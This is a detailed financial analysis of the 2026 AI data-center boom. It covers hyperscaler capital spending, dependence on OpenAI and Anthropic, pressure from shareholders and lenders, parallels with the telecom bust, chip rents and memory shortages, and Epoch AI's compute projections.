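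Meta has a harder case to make, because it doesn't rent computing to outsiders and has no cloud backlog. It says its Muse models take a lot of computing to run now. But it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and profitable once their revenue reaches scale. Fitzgerald quotes the company saying the models will be "highly profitable" if efficiency keeps improving for several years. A tenfold gain is plausible. St. Amant and colleagues at Microsoft roughly halved the number of chips needed for one hour of real traffic just by separating short requests from long ones. But if Meta's rivals improve as quickly, competition could force Meta to pass much of the saving on to users.

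### Whose money is in the backlog

Cloud contracts produce revenue only if customers can pay, and a few AI developers account for much of what cloud companies have sold. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon. If Amazon counts all of that in its backlog, Anthropic accounts for 19% of the total. Microsoft may depend even more on OpenAI. *Don't Look Up*, a post on a blog highly critical of the AI industry, cites a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI provided at least 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in fiscal 2026, or $24.1 billion.

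Cloud companies cite demand from OpenAI as proof that their spending works, but OpenAI still relies on investors to pay some of its bills. Its adjusted loss in the third quarter was slightly larger than its revenue, so investors covered about half of its costs. When OpenAI spends their money on computing, Microsoft reports revenue growth, which helps to justify the next data center. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, the cloud companies would lose some of that demand. Anthropic is a stronger customer, since its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, but most of its customers can cut their usage at short notice.

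AWS, Google Cloud and Azure also have millions of ordinary customers, so losing one developer wouldn't leave most of their capacity empty. *The AI Industry Is Losing*, on the same critical blog, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic provide 20% or more of the three companies' cloud revenue. The new AI capacity depends on those two developers far more than the older cloud business does.

### Spending that protects old revenue

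Some AI investment may bring in no new revenue. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and investors fear that people are taking questions to AI systems instead. If Google's own AI keeps those people, Alphabet keeps revenue it would otherwise have lost. That can be a good return, since search brings in about $250 billion a year and preventing a fall of one-fifth would preserve $50 billion of that. But shareholders can't observe the avoided loss, and the company will have spent several hundred billion dollars to keep the business it already had.

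Chanos puts the hyperscalers' return on newly invested capital at about 20% in July 2026, down from 40% some 18 months earlier, and thinks it could fall to 10% if spending continues at this pace. He profits when share prices fall, so his estimate needs as much caution as an executive's forecast. But he is right to focus on the return on new investment. S&P Global finds that past investment booms turned when the return on the next project no longer exceeded the cost of financing it, which can happen while the average return on existing projects is still high.

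### Falling prices

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability falls by about 71% a year. A company selling the same capability would need to sell nearly three and a half times as much each year to keep its revenue constant. St. Amant and colleagues conclude that data-center owners can maintain their returns only if their costs fall at least as fast as prices.

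Customers mostly move to better models instead of paying less for the old ones. The average price paid on OpenRouter fell by only 17% a year, and weekly usage grew from 12 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) to 164 trillion between February 2024 and October 2026. Better software lets each chip produce more tokens, so the rent for a chip can rise while the price per token falls, as happened in 2026. Falling prices become a serious problem for chip owners if usage stops growing this quickly, because their equipment costs are already fixed.

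### Why rivals keep spending anyway

Companies can have good reasons to invest even when all of them together would be better off if nobody did. Take two rivals that each earn $100 a year. An AI program costs each company $30 a year. If both have one, new customers raise each company's earnings to $110 before that cost. If only one does, it takes business from the other, and they earn $160 and $60. The table shows what one company keeps after paying for its program:

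| | Rival holds back | Rival invests |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | $100 | $60 |
| Company invests | $130 | $80 |

Investing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies invest and end up with $80 each instead of $100. Together they spend $60 to gain $20. Each is still right to invest, because it would have only $60 if it alone stopped. An investor who owns shares in both would prefer that both held back, but no manager can bring that about by cutting one company's budget.

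Uncertainty can strengthen the incentive to spend. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. If building too little would cost a company four times as much as building too much, it should build whenever the chance of needing the capacity is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. It could therefore reasonably spend even if it expected the boom to disappoint.

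This argument depends on whether falling behind does that much harm. The evidence suggests that it does for developers. A leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its share within a year, according to the formula of Zhang and colleagues. The case is weaker for a company that mainly rents out computing, because it can serve whichever developer wins. Jassy himself doesn't expect a single winner. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports his view that six to eight models could soon handle at least 95% of workloads. A company a few months behind would still have customers in that market, but none of the developers could charge very much with so many close substitutes available.

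The spending could still be worthwhile for society even if investors earn poor returns. Zhang and colleagues find that when a developer improves its model, the profit it takes from rivals is about three-quarters as large as the benefit users get without paying for it. On that measure, the industry invests slightly too little from society's point of view, though the result assumes that rivals don't change their plans in response.

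Telecom companies in the 1990s also built networks that proved useful later, after many of the companies had gone bankrupt. *AI Capex Arms Race* notes that only 5% of installed fiber capacity was in use by 2001, and that it took about a decade to fill. AI chips are in a much better position because they are in full use today. But the fiber was still usable after ten years, while a server bought in 2026 will be worth very little by 2036.

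How far a company can follow this logic depends on whether it could survive being wrong. Alphabet could write off a year's capex and still have its advertising business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that if he bought enough computing capacity for $1 trillion of revenue and revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

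## How shareholders and lenders can force spending down

A lower share price can shrink a capital budget only indirectly, because it takes no cash away from the company. It makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares and to pay staff in stock, and it gives directors and lenders a reason to press for cuts.

### What a lower share price costs

The number of new shares a company has to issue depends on its market value:

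new shares ÷ existing shares = money raised ÷ market value

Rijo reports that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter of 2026. On October 29 its main class of shares fell 12.6%, and the company lost about $500 billion of market value, the second-largest one-day loss ever, according to Morningstar's *Tech Down as Alphabet Slides* (2026). That implies a fall from about $4.0 trillion to $3.5 trillion. Raising another $12.4 billion would have increased the number of shares by 0.31% before the fall and 0.36% after it, a difference too small to give Alphabet much reason to build less.

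A company that depends on share sales is more exposed. OpenAI's plan needs about $56 billion of outside money a year. If all of it came from selling shares, OpenAI would have to increase its share count by 4.5% a year at its $1.25 trillion valuation, or by 9% a year at half that valuation.

Technology companies also pay many employees partly in shares, which uses no cash. Alphabet's stock-based pay came to $8.6 billion in the third quarter. If Alphabet paid employees cash to make up for a 12.6% fall in its share price, it would spend about $1.1 billion more a quarter, or 2% of its capex. Paying all of it in cash would have nearly doubled its $9.1 billion free cash flow deficit.

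### Who can vote against the budget

Shareholders don't normally vote on a capital budget. They elect the directors, who can replace the chief executive. At Meta and Alphabet, other shareholders have little power over who the directors are, because the founders hold shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half of Alphabet's. Both companies can also raise money without weakening the founders' control. Alphabet's June offering included a class of stock with no votes, and the $60 billion of shares that Meta may sell from early 2027 would be nonvoting.

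Amazon and Microsoft give every share one vote. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, owns less than a tenth of the company, and nobody holds a controlling stake in Microsoft. An activist investor, who buys a stake to demand changes, could therefore win a vote at either company with enough support from other shareholders. In 2013 the activist fund ValueAct secured a seat on Microsoft's board with less than 1% of the shares. The same percentage would now cost tens of billions of dollars, and the activist would still have to persuade the large index funds that more spending was a mistake.

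So far, founder control doesn't explain which companies spend most. In the third quarter, capex grew fastest at Amazon and slowest at Microsoft, and neither has a controlling founder.

Shareholders also send mixed signals. *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) reports that Microsoft's shares had fallen 21% in 2026 by late July because investors worried that it was falling behind despite its heavy spending. A manager could respond to that worry by spending either less or more. Apple's investors sent a clearer signal, pushing its shares up 15% in July while it avoided large AI outlays and used other companies' models.

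### Meta's cuts in 2022 and 2023

The best-known case of investors pressing a technology company to spend less is Meta in 2022, where they had no chance of winning a shareholder vote. Meta's shares lost 64% of their value that year. In October, it reported falling revenue and almost no free cash flow, yet forecast that capex would rise from $32–33 billion in 2022 to $34–39 billion in 2023. The shares fell about 25% the next day.

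Two days before those results, the investment firm Altimeter Capital had published an open letter to Zuckerberg. The firm asked Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce yearly capex by at least $5 billion (to $25 billion), and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's project for shared virtual worlds.

Meta announced 11,000 layoffs, about 13% of its staff, two weeks after the results. It then lowered its capex forecast in steps and spent about $28 billion in 2023, 12% less than in 2022 and 23% below the midpoint of the original forecast.

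The timing suggests that investors influenced Meta's cuts, but other factors contributed. Advertising revenue was shrinking, so Meta would have had a reason to cut costs even if nobody had sold its shares. Meta attributed one reduction in capex to a new data-center design that could handle AI, and a later one partly to cheaper servers and to delays that moved spending into 2024. Zuckerberg also ignored the request he disagreed with most. The operating loss of Reality Labs, its metaverse division, rose from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023. By 2024 Meta's total capex had risen to about $39 billion.

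Investors probably made Meta cut sooner and deeper than it would have otherwise, but they couldn't choose what it cut. South reports that Meta reduced the Reality Labs budget by 30% in 2026 and redirected money to AI. If shareholders push for lower total spending, a founder may therefore cut everything except AI. Shareholders also had the help of weak revenue in 2022, whereas Meta's revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of 2026.

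### The share-price falls of 2026

Investors sold Alphabet and Meta shares several times during 2026 after news about AI spending. Fortune (2026) reported a fall in February, and South reported one in June. *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) reported Meta's fall in October.

| Date | News | Share price | What the company did later |
|---|---|---|---|
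| February 4 | Alphabet planned capex of $175–185 billion | down more than 6% at first, after hours | raised the plan twice |
| June 5 | a press report that Meta might sell shares | down 5% to 7% | launched $35 billion of share offerings in October |
| July 23 | Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205 billion | down more than 7% | kept to the plan in October |
| October 22 | Meta raised the bottom of its capex range | down about 3% | sold about $25 billion of bonds in November |
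| October 29 | Alphabet missed forecasts for revenue and profit | down 12.6% | sold more bonds in November |

The June fall shows how expensive a share sale can be for shareholders before it happens. Meta's October and planned 2027 offerings add up to $95 billion, about 7% of its market value. If the company was worth about as much in June, its shareholders lost $70 billion to $95 billion on a report that it was considering a sale. The report may have delayed the share sale, but Meta still raised the bottom of its capex range in July.

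In July the midpoint of Alphabet's new capex guidance was about $12 billion higher than analysts had expected, according to figures from S&P Global (2026). The 7% fall in its shares cut its market value by roughly $280 billion, more than 20 times that amount, so investors must have been worried about more than one year's extra spending. Alphabet had also reported its first negative free cash flow since listing in 2004, and the rise in capex may have made investors expect more deficits. But the sell-off didn't lower expectations for future budgets. Analysts in July expected the four largest spenders to invest nearly $950 billion in 2027, and by October Fitzgerald thought $1 trillion was likely.

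Alphabet's fall in October had causes besides capex. Chittum reports that search revenue grew more slowly than the 15% analysts had expected. Four out of five S&P 500 companies rose that day, according to Fortune's *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), so investors weren't selling shares in general. Amazon's shares fell about 7% in late trading after its results, but ended the next day only 1.4% lower.

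Chip shares fell more broadly on October 30. Nvidia lost 4.2%, according to Hays Post's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026). The storage company SanDisk lost 13.5% even though its profit beat forecasts, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026). Intel fell 28.6%, but this is weaker evidence about AI because its chief executive described continuing pressure on the personal-computer industry. Marvell, another chip company, had fallen 13% the day before, but it was reportedly close to buying a company that makes optical parts, and investors often sell the buyer's shares when they dislike a deal. KLA, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, rose 5.5% that day.

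Companies in the Nasdaq-100 lost about $2 trillion of value, or 6.7%, in October, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen tiefrot* (2026). The fall was sharp for a few very large companies but far from a crash, as the S&P 500 ended the month only 3.1% below its record.

None of the companies responded to the October sell-off by cutting its budget when it reported results. Amazon and Alphabet kept their guidance, and Microsoft announced its $5 billion cut, which it blamed on late suppliers, before Alphabet's shares fell. All three made these announcements with their results, before managers had seen how investors would react. Their guidance for 2027, due early next year, will be a better test of whether investors can force spending down.

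### Credit ratings and loan terms

A downgrade from a rating agency reduces the number of lenders available to a company, though it can't stop the company from borrowing. Agencies compare a company's debts with its earnings, and they often count future rent as debt. South reports that Moody's found the hyperscalers' leases not yet on their balance sheets equaled 113% of their adjusted debt. Counting all those leases would more than double that debt.

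Most hyperscalers would still have plenty of room to borrow, because even twice their present debt would be small relative to their earnings by investment-grade standards. A downgrade would hurt Oracle much sooner. It had negative free cash flow of $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026 and raised $43 billion of debt that year.

Oracle has promised to limit its outside fundraising, but it can keep building partly because customers have agreed to prepay or bring their own hardware for $75 billion of AI contracts, according to South. The customers then have to find the money, and OpenAI may have more trouble borrowing than Oracle does.

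Loan terms can restrict weaker borrowers more directly. Suppose a young cloud company earns $1 billion a year before depreciation, interest and tax, and its loan agreement limits its debt to four times those earnings, or $4 billion. If earnings fall to $800 million, the limit falls to $3.2 billion. A company that had already borrowed the full amount would have to repay $800 million or persuade its lenders to waive the limit, just when it had less cash. Bonds sold by highly rated companies such as Alphabet seldom contain such a limit, so bondholders can refuse to lend more but have little power to demand early repayment.

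### How telecom companies lost their funding

The American telecom industry lost its funding after a boom that began in 1996, when a new law opened local telephone markets to competition. According to Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond data used in *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note that compares telecom with AI, yearly investment in communications equipment rose from about $62 billion in 1996 to more than $135 billion in 2000, after adjusting for inflation. Much of the money came from high-yield bonds, which are rated below investment grade. Telecom's share of new American high-yield bonds rose from about 15% in 1997 to nearly half by 2000.

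Companies justified the networks by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. At that rate, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. The researcher Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year, which gives an eightfold increase over the same period. The carriers had built for much faster growth in demand than was occurring.

Equipment makers also lent money to their customers. Lucent had committed about $8.1 billion, Nortel $3.1 billion and Cisco $2.4 billion, and the industry's total may have reached $25 billion to $33 billion by late 2000, or roughly $45 billion to $60 billion in today's money. Broadcom's guarantees for Anthropic, at up to $72.5 billion, exceed that range, although Broadcom has far more cash flow than most of those lenders had.

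Technology shares peaked in March 2000, but telecom companies still invested about $120 billion that year, a record. Many of the new carriers had few customers and had borrowed on the strength of their business plans. They needed new loans to finish their networks and pay interest on earlier ones, so they ran out of cash once investors stopped buying their bonds. The industry's capital spending roughly halved between 2000 and 2003.

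Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and WorldCom followed in July with $41 billion. WorldCom had also fraudulently inflated its reported profits by recording more than $3.8 billion of everyday costs as capital spending.

Companies had laid more than 80 million miles of fiber in the United States, most of which carried no traffic for years, and the price of long-distance capacity fell by around 90%. After those companies failed, later owners could buy the networks for much less than they had cost to build, and internet companies eventually used them. Shareholders did much worse; Cisco's shares, for example, fell about 89% and didn't return to their 2000 price until December 2025.

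### How far AI resembles telecom

*The Capex Cycle* identifies the source of funding as the decisive difference. It found in June 2026 that the large technology companies paid for most of their investment from established businesses and held more cash than debt. Their cash position has since weakened, but if the four largest spenders' combined free cash flow was about −$36 billion in the third quarter, their operations still covered more than four-fifths of their $210 billion of capex. With no outside funding, these four could have spent roughly $175 billion that quarter without drawing on their savings, more than they spent in any quarter of 2025.

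If outside funding stopped, these companies' capex would stop growing long before their data centers went idle, because they could fall back on their own income. The telecom carriers had no comparable income. The hyperscalers' income is somewhat less secure than it looks, though, because OpenAI and other customers pay some of their cloud bills with investors' money.

S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* divides investment booms into four phases: build, stretch, overshoot and digest. Companies invest heavily in the first two, even as interest rates rise, and cut back in the last. S&P Global thinks AI financing isn't yet as fragile as dot-com financing was, but that the main risk is companies switching from cash to debt before the returns arrive. American companies began this boom with unusually large cash reserves. In 2021, S&P 500 companies held 3.3 times their yearly capex in cash, three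 times the ratio at the dot-com peak, and they have been using up those reserves since.

The comparison fits young AI cloud companies better. Like the carriers, CoreWeave borrows to buy equipment and relies on a few customers, although those customers have signed contracts. It had about $11 billion of debt in mid-2025 and $34 billion of lease payments due by 2028, and Microsoft provided 71% of its revenue in one quarter.

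Demand is also stronger now, so a lender who seized a cluster today could probably rent it out. A long slump would hurt chip owners more than it hurt fiber owners, because chips age much faster. But faster aging could also shorten the slump, because a surplus shrinks quickly when nobody replaces old equipment.

### Why funding would probably stop suddenly

Orders for new equipment depend on how fast demand is growing, so they can fall while demand is still rising. Suppose a cloud company has 100 units of computing capacity and expects demand to grow 50%. It buys 50 more units, bringing its capacity to 150. If it expects only 10% growth the next year, it buys 15, so its orders fall by 70% even though demand is still growing. Orders to replace old chips would soften the drop, but a chipmaker would still notice it immediately.

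Lenders face a different problem, because each one depends on the others. Suppose a data center needs two rounds of loans. If it gets both, the first lenders receive $1.10 for every dollar they lent. If the second round fails, they recover only 30 cents from a half-finished building. They break even when

*p* × 1.10 + (1 − *p*) × 0.30 = 1

where *p* is the chance that the second round succeeds. That gives a threshold of 87.5%. Lenders who put the chance at 90% expect to get back $1.02, and they lend. At 85% they expect 98 cents, and they don't. A small loss of confidence can therefore take lending from the full amount to nothing. The developer could offer a higher rate, but every lender that refuses makes the others less confident about the next round.

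Share prices can be just as unstable when buyers mainly hope to sell to somebody else at a higher price. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, divide a price into the part that future earnings justify and a bubble part. In the standard theory they describe, the bubble part has to keep growing at the return investors require. If the bubble also has a chance *q* of bursting each year, it must grow faster to compensate them for that risk:

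yearly growth = (1 + required return) ÷ (1 − *q*) − 1

If investors require a 10% return and the bubble has a 20% chance of bursting each year, the bubble part of the price has to grow 37.5% a year. It can't level off, because investors who expect no further growth have no reason to hold it. Wang and Chen see this kind of pricing in parts of the AI industry, such as highly valued private developers and speculative data-center projects, but they think real revenue supports much of the value of the largest infrastructure companies. They warn that debt could amplify a fall if lenders rely on AI assets as collateral.

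Official institutions have raised the same concern about debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that a fall in AI share prices could then also cause losses on loans. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that even a moderate correction in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by a few tenths of a percentage point.

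Central banks often cut interest rates when markets fall, but high inflation could make that difficult. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5.30% in October 2026, its highest since 2002. Xinhua reported that on the day chip shares fell, one senior Federal Reserve official said the bank needed to act soon against inflation, and another said the main question was how far and how fast rates would rise. Lower rates might not rescue AI borrowers anyway. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, but the largest telecom bankruptcies came the following year.

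At the largest companies, capex would fall more slowly than funding because of existing purchase commitments. A young cloud company that needs its next loan to pay its builders might have to stop work within weeks.

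## Whether money or physical supply limits growth now

A data center may be unfinished because its owner has run out of money or because equipment such as a transformer hasn't arrived. Prices, order books and budgets usually show which. In 2026 they pointed mainly to physical shortages until October, at least for the large technology companies. Since November the signs have been mixed.

### How to tell the two limits apart

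| What outsiders can observe | If physical supply is the limit | If money is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for chips already running | rises | falls |
| Orders for chips and buildings | buyers wait in line | buyers cancel or postpone |
| Capital budgets | go partly unspent because deliveries are late | shrink although suppliers could deliver |
| Sites with power and chips available | owners finish them | owners stop for lack of funds |
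| Suppliers' terms | higher prices | lower prices or easier credit |

Rents can also fall because customers want less computing or because a large batch of new chips has arrived, so rents are more informative when compared with chip sales. If rents fall while sales keep growing, supply is catching up with demand. If both fall, buyers have lost either interest or funding, and lending terms help show which.

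A shortage of one input can also look like a surplus of another. When buildings are scarce, running chips gain value, but uninstalled chips lose value because their owners have nowhere to plug them in. Unsold servers can therefore result from a physical limit.

### Chip rents before and after October

For most of the year, rental prices suggested that supply was scarce. Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of the 30% rise in chip-hour prices in early 2026, because both were buying capacity so quickly. The AI cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 1, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

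Some chip rental prices dropped sharply in November. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips fell 30% to 40% within weeks, according to The Information, as relayed in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). SpaceX cut its rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some startups had committed to more capacity than they could use.

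Hourly rents held up better. The rate for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, fell about 9% in November, but at $8.92 in early December it was still 40% higher than the $6.38 of three months before. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), which reports these figures, estimates that a cloud company can recover the price of its chips in about nine months at current rents.

财联社 gives three reasons for the fall in long-term rents: new American export rules, higher financing costs and delays in building data centers. Of these, only the financing costs are a limit on money. The export rules stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, so some of those chips should go to American customers instead.

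Large training clusters may not have become cheaper. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that prices were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Training needs tight connections because the chips constantly exchange results. Musk sells this capacity, so he has a reason to describe demand as strong. But SpaceX's new rate for small clusters is about what Anthropic and Google already pay for large ones, so the price cut mostly removed a premium small customers had been paying.

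The gap between short and long contracts gives an idea of how long renters expect the shortage to last. In October, CoreWeave was earning about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts at several companies paid $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected these prices. Suppose an owner could earn $40 million in the first year, and that a five-year contract pays $13.45 million a year, the average at the cloud company Nscale. The two choices bring in the same total if rent in each of the other four years averages

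(5 × 13.45 − 40) ÷ 4 = $6.8 million

That is less than the $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year it takes to recover the construction cost over five years. Renters therefore seem to expect computing to get much cheaper soon. The calculation exaggerates the expected price drop, because some five-year contracts may predate the latest price rises and owners accept lower rent in return for certainty.

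Although rents had fallen, Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. The drop in rents therefore looks more like supply catching up than buyers running out of money, although many of Nvidia's customers placed their orders well before November.

### Late buildings and scarce memory

Microsoft's $5 billion budget cut, which the company blamed on late suppliers, is the clearest case of money going unspent because of a physical delay. Microsoft underspent its third-quarter forecast by about the same amount, so it apparently doesn't expect to catch up by December. It can't have lacked the money, because it was still paying for its data centers from its own cash.

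The companies that were late may have lacked money, however. Microsoft rents capacity from young cloud companies that borrow at much higher rates than it does. If one of them couldn't finance a building on time, Microsoft would report a late delivery, which would look like a physical shortage even though the cause was financial.

Memory chips are scarce for everyone. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary memory rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Manufacturers have moved most of their production to memory for AI chips and servers, but new factories won't add much capacity until 2027 or 2028. Managers at SK Hynix, one of the three main producers, have warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

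Power could become the tighter limit as chip production grows. JPMorgan estimated in June that chipmakers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026, according to figures quoted by Parekh. An H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment. If the 2027 chips need the same on average, they will require about 40 gigawatts, roughly the combined capacity of all US data centers in 2024. The average is uncertain because some chips will use less power than an H100 and Nvidia's newest use more. 中财网 reports that investors already worry about more chips being made than data centers can house.

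### Where money already limits building

Some weaker borrowers have probably reached a financial limit already. CoreWeave pays about 7% interest on 96% of its debt, because most of the customers behind that debt have top credit ratings. But buyers of its ordinary bonds, which fund its next data centers, now want 15% to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

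That difference can decide whether a site is worth building. Suppose a megawatt of capacity costs $50 million to build and earns Nscale's average of $13.45 million a year for five years. Repaying the cost in equal yearly payments takes $12.2 million a year at 7% and $15.1 million at 15.5%. Before running costs, the rent covers the payments at 7% but not at 15.5%. The building would still have some value after five years, but a lender charging 15.5% may not want to rely on that. A financially strong company could therefore go ahead with a site that a weaker one would have to abandon, even with the same chips and grid connection.

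Suppliers can hide this limit by lending their own credit. 中财网 reports that Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers. For a buyer that can't borrow cheaply, a guarantee works much like a price cut.

Canceled projects would be stronger evidence that money limits growth, but they are easy to miss. A company that can't get a loan may never announce the site, and one that stops work can blame the electricity grid. 财联社 mentions higher financing costs but doesn't name a project that stopped because of them. OpenAI's unfinished funding round shows that a developer can raise less than it wants, but that is weaker evidence than a data center left empty when power and chips are available.

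### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI asked how large a training run would be physically possible by 2030 if training compute kept growing about fourfold a year. Its answer was about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4. The table shows the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Operations in the largest possible run |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
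| Power across many American sites, 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Minimum time for each step of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to limit growth first and chip manufacturing second. Its power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be about 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that simpler arithmetic would double that gain, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Llama, or 6 gigawatts.

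Training compute has since kept pace. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and fivefold yearly growth from there would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in 2029. But the assumption about longer runs looks doubtful. If frontier runs have settled at about two months, as some reports suggest, the power needed roughly triples, to about 17 gigawatts. That is far more than Epoch AI expected any single campus to have by 2030, so developers would have to spread the run across many sites.

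The study correctly named high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in AI chips, as one of the two main limits on chip production. The other limit it named was advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor.

It didn't cover whether anyone would pay for such a run. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilization, 2 × 10²⁹ operations would cost about $370 billion. If computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 each year until 2030, the cost falls to about $76 billion, excluding experiments and failed runs. Investors could therefore decline to fund a physically possible run because they think it is a bad investment.

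### How delay turns into a financial limit

Epoch AI has also argued that larger projects take longer to plan and build, and that the delay itself discourages investors. It expects them to fund growth in steps, waiting to see what one generation of computing earns before paying for the next. Each wait includes the lead time, the period between planning a project and putting the resulting model into use:

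| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

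Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, though it uses eight months elsewhere in the same argument and considers four months plausible. If each tenfold increase adds a year, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend would suggest.

The delay can become a shortage of money. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion of computing today, and its needs could grow by 50% a year or triple every year. Its lenders will fund only what it could repay if growth is slower, so it will run short of money if its needs triple.

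| Time until the new site opens | Needed if growth is slow | Needed if growth is fast | Share of the fast case that lenders fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $15 billion | $30 billion | 50% |
| 3 years | $34 billion | $270 billion | 13% |

In the example, lenders fund a smaller share only because they have to decide earlier, not because they are more cautious about risk. If demand does triple every year, the developer will run out of computing in the third year. This will look like a physical shortage, but it will have happened because nobody made the necessary loan three years earlier.

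Waiting for a site to open also adds financing costs. If a company spends $10 billion at the start of construction and investors require 10% a year, the site has to be worth $11 billion if it opens a year later, or $13.3 billion if it opens after three years. Paying in stages reduces this cost.

Companies can shorten the delay. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Very large sites also open one building at a time, so lenders can stop partway if the early buildings earn too little. The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted wasn't visible at OpenAI in 2026. Epoch AI projected that the company's compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI expected its compute spending to triple. Higher prices accounted for part of that increase.

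### Scarcity makes each unit of computing more expensive

Even a developer that can always outbid its rivals gets less for its money when supply is short. After a 30% rise in rents, the same budget buys 23% less computing.

Memory raises the cost of new chips in the same way. According to Matsuoka, it now makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's parts. If a chip's parts cost $100, including $45 for memory, then before a 90% rise in memory prices the memory would have cost about $24 and all the parts about $79. The parts now cost 27% more with no gain in speed, assuming the price of high-bandwidth memory has risen as much as that of ordinary memory. Nvidia could absorb some of the increase, but rising costs have led it to change its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

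Over several years the effect on training budgets is large. In Matsuoka's model, a frontier run costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and its compute grows 2.5 times a year. If the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, a run in 2030 costs

1.5 × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ = $18.5 billion

If the memory shortage lasts and the cost falls by only 10% a year, the same run costs about $38 billion, roughly double the $18.5 billion it would otherwise cost. That ratio doesn't depend on the starting figure, which is three times the *International AI Safety Report*'s estimate for current runs. Investors who would have paid $18.5 billion might refuse to pay twice as much.

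### Deliberate restraint

A training run can also start late because the developer chooses to wait. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and alignment means making the model behave as its developers intend.

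Anthropic had roughly $225 billion in cash and available credit after its share sale, so a lack of money doesn't explain this delay. A general chip shortage is also unlikely. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100. A new frontier run probably needs newer chips, but a company badly short of computing power would have found some use for the H200s.

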